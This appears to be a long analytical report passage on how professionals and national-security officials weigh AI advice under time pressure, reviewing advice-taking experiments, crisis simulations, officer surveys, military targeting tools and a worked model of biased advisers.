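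The online workers again gave the algorithm more weight than the human advisers. The professionals discounted both heavily, giving advice a weight below the 0.30 or so that is common in such experiments. The weight differed by 0.60 standard deviations between professionals and online workers, about twice the 0.29 difference between the algorithm and human labels. The result is therefore poor evidence of algorithm aversion, because the professionals seem to have been reluctant to move towards any adviser's estimate.

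The professionals' knowledge may explain some of this. Yaniv's better-informed judges also discounted advice more, and Logg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which practising attorneys gave advice on verdicts less weight than law students did. But Logg and colleagues included the photograph and a question about car sales because the professionals had no special knowledge of either, and they describe the professionals as less open to advice of any kind. That looks more like a habit than a judgment about who knew more. The habit could come from age, seniority or work that teaches people to distrust a figure without a source. The advice was a bare number, and an intelligence analyst would normally ask where it came from.

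The professionals were not full-time forecasters either. They rated how often they made forecasts at work at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 ("barely ever") to 7 (several times a day), compared with 2.3 for the online workers.

### Whether discounting cost them accuracy

Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals' discounting made them less accurate. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as human, but the online workers were more accurate than the professionals when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm.

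The Brier score measured forecast error on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better and a 50% forecast always scores 0.5. The tournament's advice had mixed results on the three events.

| Event | Advice | Outcome | Error score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers over 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016 | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| A North American country, the EU or an EU member imposes sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
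| The United Kingdom starts the formal process of leaving the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes, on 29 March | 0.42 |

The advice scored 0.68 on average, which is worse than answering 50% to everything. A judge who began at 50% on all three questions would have lost accuracy by taking the advice, scoring 0.51 with a weight of 0.2, 0.55 with a weight of 0.5 and 0.68 by adopting it outright. The advice could help only people whose first forecasts were worse than that, such as somebody who had been 80% sure that Tesla would reach its target.

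This doesn't mean that the forecasters were incompetent, since events with a probability of 12% happen about one time in eight. If the sanctions had come three days later, the advice would have averaged 0.18. The measured loss in accuracy from discounting therefore depends heavily on which side of New Year one announcement fell. Three events are too few to show how much accuracy professionals lose by discounting good forecasts in general.

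Averaged over both groups, the "algorithm" label made almost no difference to accuracy, so if it made the online workers more accurate, it must have made the professionals less accurate. That is puzzling because the professionals gave little weight to advice under either label, so changing the label should hardly have affected their forecasts. Only about 35 professionals saw each label, so some of their apparent loss of accuracy may be chance.

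The finding that professionals took less advice is better supported. The difference was large, and Logg and colleagues preregistered their analysis and published the data. Moore co-authored both this study and the disputed study of blurred photographs, but Gino did not work on this one. The main weakness is that the two groups differed in age, sex and the prize offered as well as in profession, as Logg and colleagues partly acknowledge.

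The experiment also dates from 2016, judging by its questions about that year, when few officials had used anything like a modern chatbot. Its "algorithm" gave no reasons for its answer, whereas a language model can give several pages of them. If the professionals discounted the number because it came without an explanation, they might give a language model's advice more weight, whether or not its explanation was sound.

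### Crises with an AI system in charge

The professionals in Logg's study could take their time, and their answers had no consequences for them. Christopher Whyte, who studies homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University, has tried to reproduce an official's situation more closely by putting professionals into simulated crises.

His *Bolts from the blue* reports two large simulations with military and policy professionals. Some participants faced the crisis without AI, some had an AI support tool, and others dealt with an AI system that had the authority to make decisions. According to the VCU Wilder School, the public-affairs school where Whyte teaches, participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge of several aspects of the crisis. Those who had AI only as a tactical aid behaved much more like people in a traditional crisis.

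Whyte doesn't think familiarity would end the hesitation. In his account, a new technology adds uncertainty about what the system can do, who is in command and who is morally responsible. Using the system more often might settle doubts about its abilities but would leave doubts about responsibility. A clinician who worries about the legal consequences of overruling a recommendation has a similar problem, however well the system performs.

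Hesitating over advice can have the opposite effect from discounting it. In the judge-advisor experiments, a judge who does nothing keeps the first estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 0. If an AI system has the authority to act, an official who does nothing lets its decision stand. Asking for more intelligence is sensible if there is time to receive it, but an official who is still waiting for a report with ten minutes left has in effect followed the system.

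The result for AI as a support tool is also ambiguous. People may behave as usual because they ignore the tool, or because it recommends what they would have done anyway. To tell which, Whyte would need each participant's choice before and after the advice. Similar behaviour with and without the tool is evidence against a dramatic change in how professionals handle a crisis, but they could still be giving the advice moderate weight or none.

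*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports a comparable result. Across its crisis simulations, the AI's level of capability had no observable effect on strategy. At every level, participants tended to combine several instruments of power, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. But broad strategy is a coarse measure. An AI could change how likely an official thought an attack was, or which warning the official believed, without changing the mix of diplomacy and pressure that followed.

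### Restraint and recklessness

Whyte's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Machine Problem* (2025) describes a related simulation for people who work in homeland security and emergency management. According to its abstract, they came from across the United States, while the VCU Wilder School describes almost 700 American and European professionals. When AI tools were visibly shaping the crisis, participants became wary of overstepping and less willing to act assertively. This did not happen when there was no AI or when it gave only limited help to human analysts. The effects depended partly on participants' training.

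A minority, who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession and human expertise altogether, reacted in the opposite way. Faced with an AI-based threat, they accepted risks and pressed ahead rashly. Most of the professionals thought that AI could add to human abilities. Whyte's term "Great Machine" echoes the discredited "Great Man" theory, which explained history through the actions of exceptional individuals. People with the "Great Machine" outlook treat AI as a single overwhelming force rather than a set of tools with particular strengths and weaknesses.

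In Whyte's experiment, a strong belief in AI was associated with recklessness, although one might expect it to make officials defer to AI. Perhaps waiting seems pointless to someone who thinks an opponent's AI will soon be unstoppable, but that is a guess, and the belief may not have caused the recklessness. Whyte could randomly assign the kind of AI that participants met, but not what they already thought about their profession's future. People who expect AI to replace them may be more fatalistic, or more inclined to take risks, in any crisis.

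The AI in this simulation was partly the source of the danger as well as an adviser. The professionals' choices show how they respond to events that AI is influencing. An official could be reckless towards an adversary's AI system while discounting advice from their own, or be cautious towards the adversary because their own system recommended it.

VCU Wilder School adds that national-security organisations design their training to reduce hesitation in uncertain situations. That makes sense when the main danger is delay, but it could do harm if hesitating gives an official time to notice that an AI system has misread the situation. The effect depends on how good the system's decisions are and how quickly somebody can check them, so Whyte's participants might have been right to hold back in some scenarios and wrong in others.

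### Officers' trust in AI

Surveys can reach more senior people than most experiments can, but they usually measure attitudes rather than reactions to advice. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were aged 36 to 55, and the US military draws its future generals and admirals from officers like these.

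The study was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate descriptions whose features vary at random so that the researcher can estimate each feature's effect. Each officer rated nine scenarios about a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war. The scenarios differed in nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed and the regulations that applied. Officers chose a level of trust from strong distrust to strong trust, and Lushenko converted these answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

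Civilian deaths affected officers' trust in AI most, with the highest number reducing it by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 over moderate precision, and full autonomy reduced it by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with humans. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more under international regulation than under none. Whether China, France or Israel also used the technology made no reliable difference.

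The officers' average trust in AI was higher than their comments suggest. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Yet average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control. If the middle of the scale means neither trust nor distrust, officers mildly trusted even the kind of AI they liked least. In a 2024 commentary for Brookings, Lushenko describes service members as questioning the merits of working in teams with machines. People can have such doubts and still lean towards trust on a five-point scale, which is one reason to be careful with headlines about either their doubts or their trust.

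The survey is limited as evidence on advice-taking because the officers read how precise the system was and how many people had died before they said whether they trusted it. An official in a crisis has to decide before learning either. The survey shows what officers would want to know about a system, including its precision, which bears directly on how much weight its advice deserves. It cannot show what they would do without that information.

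The scenarios also describe systems based on the ground, in the air or in space, which are closer to weapons than to advisers. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from the battlefield to strategic decisions, because the same officers have to connect the two. He suggests that researchers who doubt this repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. That would be a better test, because an officer might welcome an AI system that intercepts missiles and still resist one that recommends whether to negotiate.

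People may use a system they distrust. Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve technologies they don't trust, and calls this a serious problem. An officer might do so because superiors expect it or because every alternative looks worse. Sah and colleagues' judges likewise followed confident advisers more than their trust ratings would suggest.

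Concern about blame may influence how much officers trust and use AI. Officers who favoured requiring approval from Congress for military AI trusted it somewhat more, though the result was only marginally significant. Lushenko suggests that political approval may help protect commanders when something goes wrong. If so, official approval could lead officers to rely more on an AI system without improving its advice.

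### The 2026 survey of practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of over 100 practitioners on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. According to the report's foreword, the number of respondents was meant to keep the sample from leaning too far either way. A larger sample can't ensure balance, which depends on who agrees to answer.

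Most respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. They tended to favor safety over speed, and would not give priority to developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems. They also named speed of response as the most important gap in defending against AI threats. These views are consistent, but they could favor different actions in an emergency. An official who thinks the government should develop AI cautiously may still use whatever system is available if the alternative is responding too late.

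Respondents broadly agreed that the government lacks the capacity to test AI systems independently. This bears more directly on advice-taking than their general views of AI do, because the cadets took more advice from an adviser described as extensively tested, and the war-college officers wanted to know how precise a system was. If the government can't do the testing, officials have to rely on the developer for such information or go without it. The foreword, co-written by a retired air force general, warns from the Pentagon's early experience with military AI that algorithms fail where the data is worst, where testing was inadequate and when the stakes are highest. All three conditions could easily occur together in a crisis.

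The foreword also warns that officials who misjudge AI may rely on it too much in one field and dismiss it in another. A survey can find the beliefs that would lead to either mistake, but it can't show whether officials make those mistakes.

### Professionals without deadlines

None of these studies reports a time limit on the professionals' decisions. The closest is Lushenko's attention check, which treated completion times of one to ten minutes as normal. Officers within that range spent about a minute or less on each scenario, but they could have taken longer. Lushenko says his survey did not reproduce the stresses of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep. A simulated crisis may feel urgent to participants, but the effect of that urgency can't be determined without giving different groups different deadlines.

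The aircraft and drone experiments imposed time limits of a few seconds, but their participants were cadets, members of the public and a small number of officers. The studies of pathologists and trauma clinicians involved experienced professionals, but on tasks that had little in common with judging a foreign government.

Logg and colleagues' experiment could be repeated with a deadline for half of the professionals, but 70 people would be too few. Individual weights of advice vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 in their photograph tasks. By the usual rule for planning experiments, two groups of 35 answering one question each would reliably detect only differences of about 0.24 or more. The pathologists' reliance rose by 0.06 under time pressure, and detecting a change that small would take more than 500 professionals in each group. Researchers would need far fewer if each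 person answered many questions, some with a deadline and some without, as the pathologists did.

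## How a crisis could turn discounting into dependence

No experiment has put senior officials under a real deadline, so any account of how they might come to depend on an AI system has to combine findings about other people, and some of the links between those findings are guesses. It also has to start from how much time a crisis leaves an official and what officials already use AI for.

### What counts as a crisis

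Foreign-policy scholars use "crisis" more narrowly than newspapers do. Charles Hermann (1969), in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, defined it as a situation that threatens decision makers' high-priority goals, leaves them little time to respond before the situation changes, and takes them by surprise. He hypothesised that decisions follow a substantially different course when all three features are present than when only one or two are. Decision makers act on the situation as they see it, so whether they are in a crisis depends on the threat, time and surprise they perceive. Margaret Hermann and Dayton (2014), in *Transboundary Crises Through the Eyes of Policymakers*, studied 81 cases and found that perceived urgency and surprise helped shape how policymakers reached decisions and managed the crisis.

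In *The Crisis Approach*, Boin and 't Hart (2007) use a later definition that keeps threat and time pressure but replaces surprise with great uncertainty. Surprise and uncertainty both matter for an AI adviser, because a surprising event is more likely to be unlike anything in the system's training data, and uncertainty makes the system's answer hard to check.

Charles Hermann's examples give an idea of how long American officials had.

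| Event | First step | Decision | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's attack on the South, 1950 | President Truman's first meeting, on a Sunday evening | Commitment of ground troops, early on Friday | About four and a half days |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | President Kennedy's first session, on a Tuesday morning | Proclamation of the blockade, the next Tuesday | One week |
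| Soviet blockade of Berlin, 1948 | Soviet forces began to stop traffic | Call for an airlift to start the next day | One day at most |
| End of British aid to Greece, 1947 | Britain's note to Washington | The policy that became the Marshall Plan | About fifteen weeks |

Hermann counts only Korea and Cuba as crises. American officials had expected trouble in Berlin, where General Clay had proposed an airlift by early April, and they had time to explore new ideas in 1947.

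Four days is long enough to form a view, consult colleagues and question an AI system closely, so a ten-second countdown is a poor model of a president's choice about war. It better represents the smaller judgments that feed into that choice, such as whether a radar track is hostile. Hermann also notes that a detected missile attack could leave even less time to decide than Korea did. The people who supply a president with information are therefore likely to feel the most pressure to rely on a machine, and the president may never see that pressure.

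### What officials use AI for in 2026

The best-documented use of AI advice in government is in choosing military targets. The Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir, combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. Defense Department officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven and a companion data platform had let American forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven, as Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

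Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes, but that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. If each target took one person half an hour to review, about ten reviewers working at any one time could have kept up. None of these accounts gives review times, which would be the best evidence on whether people checked the system's suggestions or just approved them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this concern at a September hearing in Washington.

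Newer tools come closer to recommending what to do. In June, the Pentagon launched Agent Network to shorten the time between receiving intelligence and giving commanders options, according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department). The tool aims to offer new target options "within seconds", according to the headline of Tucker (2026), *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents will recommend courses of action, and quotes Stanley's promise to keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. In the experiments' terms, that promise makes the commander the judge, but a judge can still adopt the advice in full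 every time (a weight of 1).

Staffs also use AI to decide what a commander reads. In *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, Vincent (2026) interviewed the chief data and AI officer of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* recounts the interview and notes that nobody has independently confirmed its figures. One tool picked out and summarised State Department cables that might affect the command's work, such as those on whether a country would allow overflights. Another summarised the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, which used to take four to five hours of staff time.

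Summaries like these can mislead without giving any advice. If a tool leaves out the one cable that mattered, the commander has no recommendation to discount or adopt, so the mistake won't show up in the weight of advice.

Civilian examples are rarer. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent for the White House's World Cup task force that cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. None of these accounts describes a president or minister asking an AI system whether to escalate or negotiate. Some leaders may do so privately, but the public evidence is about targets, logistics and paperwork.

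### The path, step by step

Suppose a warning reaches an official at night, and the government needs an answer by morning. The official has time to read only part of the evidence, so they form either no first judgment or one they know is poor. After months of useful answers from an AI system, the official asks it first out of habit, and it immediately gives a long, confident answer. The colleagues who might object are asleep or have used the same system.

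The table marks how far researchers have tested each step. "Tested" means on professionals of some kind.

| Step | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less time makes people rely on advice more | Tested, with mixed results | Pathologists relied on AI slightly more; Belgian cadets and officers did not follow wrong AI advice more |
| Less time weakens the first judgment | Tested | Pathologists made larger errors when working alone |
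| People with no first judgment follow more bad advice | Tested on lay people only | Puzzle-solvers working against a timer |
| People who doubt themselves take more advice | Tested on lay people only | Coin-counting with blurred photographs |
| A crisis makes officials doubt themselves | Conjecture | None |
| A fluent, confident adviser gets more weight | Tested on lay people only | Guesses about strangers' weight; readers of chatbot explanations |
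| Without a dissenting adviser, people give up more right answers | Tested on lay people only | Online workers with panels of AI advisers |
| A crisis deprives officials of a second opinion | Conjecture | None |
| Trust learned on one system or task carries over to another | Tested on lay people only | Drivers of partly automated cars |
| The steps combine to make officials dependent | Conjecture | None |

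The effects of the first few steps should not be added together, because a deadline probably increases reliance partly by making people's judgments worse and partly by making them doubt those judgments. The pathologists' rise of 0.06 may already include both effects. Advice deserves more weight when the first judgment is poorer, so an official who went no further along the path than this might decide better by relying on advice more.

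Dependence would come mainly from the later steps, because they can increase reliance even if the advice doesn't improve. Some of the conditions for them already exist. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data, according to the AI chief quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). One system is quicker to consult than eight, but its users get no warning from disagreement between systems. Hermann also expected officials in a crisis to keep personal antagonisms in check because they feel a need for consensus. That need could make them less willing to object to an answer the group has accepted.

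The evidence on habit comes from driving. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes an email in which Tesla's then president said he had grown so comfortable with Autopilot that he missed his exits while busy with emails and calls. It also cites a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust in it over to other systems that might be less capable. An official could similarly come to trust an AI adviser's summaries of cables and then extend that trust to its judgments about a rival's intentions.

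Chatbot use in the Pentagon is widespread. CDAO, the office that Stanley heads, reports a million users and nearly 40 million prompts on its platform GenAI.mil, and War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* reports 1.5 million users in six months. But CDAO's figures average about 40 prompts per user, which is too few to suggest that the typical user depends on the system, though a smaller group could be using it all day.

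Even the first step might not happen. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that faster detection of a missile launch could give leaders more time to think. An official who gets the facts an hour earlier has an extra hour to form a first judgment.

### When the adviser leans one way

The deserved-weight formula assumed that the adviser's errors average out to zero. Suppose instead that the adviser's estimates are too high by an amount b on average, and vary around that average with variance A. The judge is unbiased, with variance J, and the two sets of errors are independent. A judge who gives the advice a weight of w also takes on w times the bias, so

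expected squared error = (1 − w)² × J + w² × (A + b²)

The squared bias has the same effect as extra variance in the adviser, which gives

deserved weight = J / (J + A + b²)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an official estimates how many missile launchers an adversary has moved to a border, with a typical error of 20. An AI system's estimates have a typical error of 10 around their own average. If that average is correct, the best weight to give the system's estimate is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. But if the system mistakes decoys for launchers and counts 20 too many on average, the best weight falls to 400 / (400 + 100 + 400), or 0.44. An official who doesn't know this and still uses 0.8 ends up 16 launchers too high on average. At a weight of 0.3, the bias adds only 6.

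| System's average overcount | Deserved weight | Typical error at a weight of 0.3 | Typical error at a weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 14.3 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 14.6 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 15.5 | 18.3 |
| 30 | 0.29 | 16.9 | 25.6 |

An official who discounts advice, keeping its weight at 0.3, gives up much of the benefit of a good adviser but loses little if the adviser is badly biased. With these numbers, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.8 improves accuracy as long as the bias is below about 15 launchers. Once the bias exceeds about 22, an official who gives the system's advice a weight of 0.8 does worse than one who ignores it.

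The bias is also hard to notice. This system's estimates vary less than the official's, so it looks reliable, and asking it again produces a similar number. Only a comparison with the true count would reveal the bias, and that count may come too late in a crisis.

Having several officials doesn't help much if they all rely heavily on the same system. Suppose five officials average their estimates, and each has a typical error of 20 and makes independent mistakes. Without the system, the group's typical error is 8.9. If each official first gives the system's biased estimate a weight of 0.3, the group's error is 9.2. At a weight of 0.8 it is 18.0, almost as large as one official's error without the system. Real officials read many of the same reports, so averaging would help them less than this, and it still wouldn't remove the system's bias.

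A crisis could well make bias worse. Horowitz points out that a system for detecting nuclear attacks would have to learn from simulated data, because there have been hardly any real attacks. Bias can also have a political origin. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, note that an assistant built by the Defense Department might recommend different actions from one built elsewhere, and that the best-funded agencies are the most likely to build the strongest systems. An official in another department might suspect this kind of bias and discount the advice, while someone in the department that built the system might share its assumptions and see no bias.

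### Rejecting the machine, or stalling

Pressure can also lead people to disregard a machine that is correct. When the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship was also fighting Iranian vessels, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. The Vincennes's AEGIS combat system correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft and fired. Nearly 300 people died.

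It is less clear that the crew distrusted the system. Kahn and colleagues write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, but Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion in *What is Human in Judgment?*. The difference matters for prevention. Better training in when to trust AEGIS might help a crew that rejects a correct answer, but a crew that never takes in the answer needs a clearer display or fewer things to attend to at once.

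Hermann's account suggests another reason. He expected decision makers in a crisis to have little new information, and so to fall back on their existing beliefs about whether the other side was hostile. The Vincennes crew had strong reasons to expect an attack. If pressure strengthens prior beliefs, officials may give less weight to an AI system that contradicts those beliefs than they would on an ordinary day, and a system that agrees may make them surer of a mistake. A single disaster can't show how often this happens, since nobody investigates the many times a crew ignored a machine and no harm followed.

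Ignoring a machine can also be right. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated an incoming American nuclear attack. Horowitz recounts how the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead. A general rule to trust machines more would have helped on the Vincennes but could have been catastrophic in Petrov's case.

Officials might also take longer to decide, as professionals did in the simulations where an AI system had authority to act. Chivvis and Kavanagh gathered technology and regional experts to discuss an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military actions and explained the likely consequences. Before they would trust its proposals, the experts wanted to know how the system worked and then to weigh what it proposed against the views of the people in the room.

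The same workshop raised the opposite possibility. One expert compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that pressure to go along with such an adviser could be strong when time is short. The workshop did not measure how far anyone moved towards the AI's view, so it cannot show which of these two plausible hypotheses is right.

Which one comes true may depend on how the AI system normally reaches the people who decide. Hermann expected crisis decisions to move to a small group at the top, who can bypass the usual procedures. If the system's output ordinarily arrives through a department's staff, leaders who bypass the staff could lose the system too, and be left with the few people they trust. If leaders have the system on their own desks, they could keep using it without the staff.

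When the crisis happens may also matter. Horowitz describes a cycle in which people first expect too much of a new technology and miss its errors, then trust it too little after it has improved, and eventually judge it about right. Officials in the second phase would discount a good system. Horowitz is writing about nuclear weapons, where he thinks there is too little evidence to support even a weak empirical claim about the effect of AI.

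### Staff and procedure

Judges in the laboratory see the advice themselves and decide alone. An official usually has staff who read the advice first, and a good analyst may notice that half of the "launchers" are decoys. Staff can also dilute the advice. If an analyst averages her own estimate with the AI system's, and the official gives her figure a weight of 0.5, the system's estimate has a weight of 0.25 in the final answer.

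But the same advice can reach the official twice. Suppose the official has already given the system's estimate a weight of 0.3, and then averages the result with the figure of an analyst who gave the system a weight of 0.5. The final estimate is 40% the system's, 35% the official's own and 25% the analyst's. The system has more influence than either person, although neither gave it more than half the weight. If the analyst's paper doesn't mention the system, the official will take her figure as a separate opinion that happens to agree. No experiment covered here has tested this arrangement.

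Staff can only catch errors if they still read the material. The 15-second summary at Transportation Command replaced hours of work in which people may have noticed things that didn't fit, although some of that time was probably spent compiling slides. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system drew up courses of action in under a minute, while human planners took about 19 minutes. Evaluators rated 97% of the AI system's courses of action viable, compared with 48% of the planners'. The vendor had cleaned the data beforehand, and an operator called the results an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. The article recommends shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keeping the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it, because a staff with too little redundancy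 may cope badly in combat. That seems sensible, but people who no longer produce the information may gradually lose the knowledge they need to question it.

Large organisations can act on a machine's mistakes even when they have plenty of time. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn and colleagues, describes a case in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches of the British Post Office. The system did not use AI, and there was no emergency, but the prosecutors preferred to believe that hundreds of people had stolen money rather than that the software was wrong.

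Procedure can also determine in advance what people do when time runs out. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS are similar air-defence systems, and both can fire without a human command. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because operators facing a ballistic missile have very little time. Patriot crews trained with rote drills, and the system had performed well in the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 friendly-fire accidents, operators confirmed an attack on a track that the system had misidentified. The Navy, by contrast, assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track and taught them that the equipment might be faulty. Under a 1991 Navy manual, however, crews who were short of time were to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if it had not sent a correct identification reply.

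Both services had therefore written time pressure into their rules, but the Army's rule favoured the machine's answer and the Navy's favoured caution towards the aircraft. Two systems, each with one well-known set of failures, can't show that procedure caused the difference, and the manual dates from after the Vincennes disaster. But they make it doubtful that a short deadline always pushes people in the same direction.

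Depending on the machine is sometimes the right procedure. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer sets the angle better than they can. The Navy can check this against a great many launches. A government has no comparable record for an AI system's advice on whether a rival is bluffing, so it would have much less reason to require its officials to defer to that advice.

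Contingency plans are another kind of procedure. Hermann argued that when officials expect a threat, they prepare a response and then carry it out almost by reflex, with little time to consider alternatives. A plan that people wrote without AI could stand in for the missing first judgment and give an official something to compare with the system's answer. If an AI system helped write the plan, officials would need to have questioned its advice months earlier, when nothing seemed urgent.
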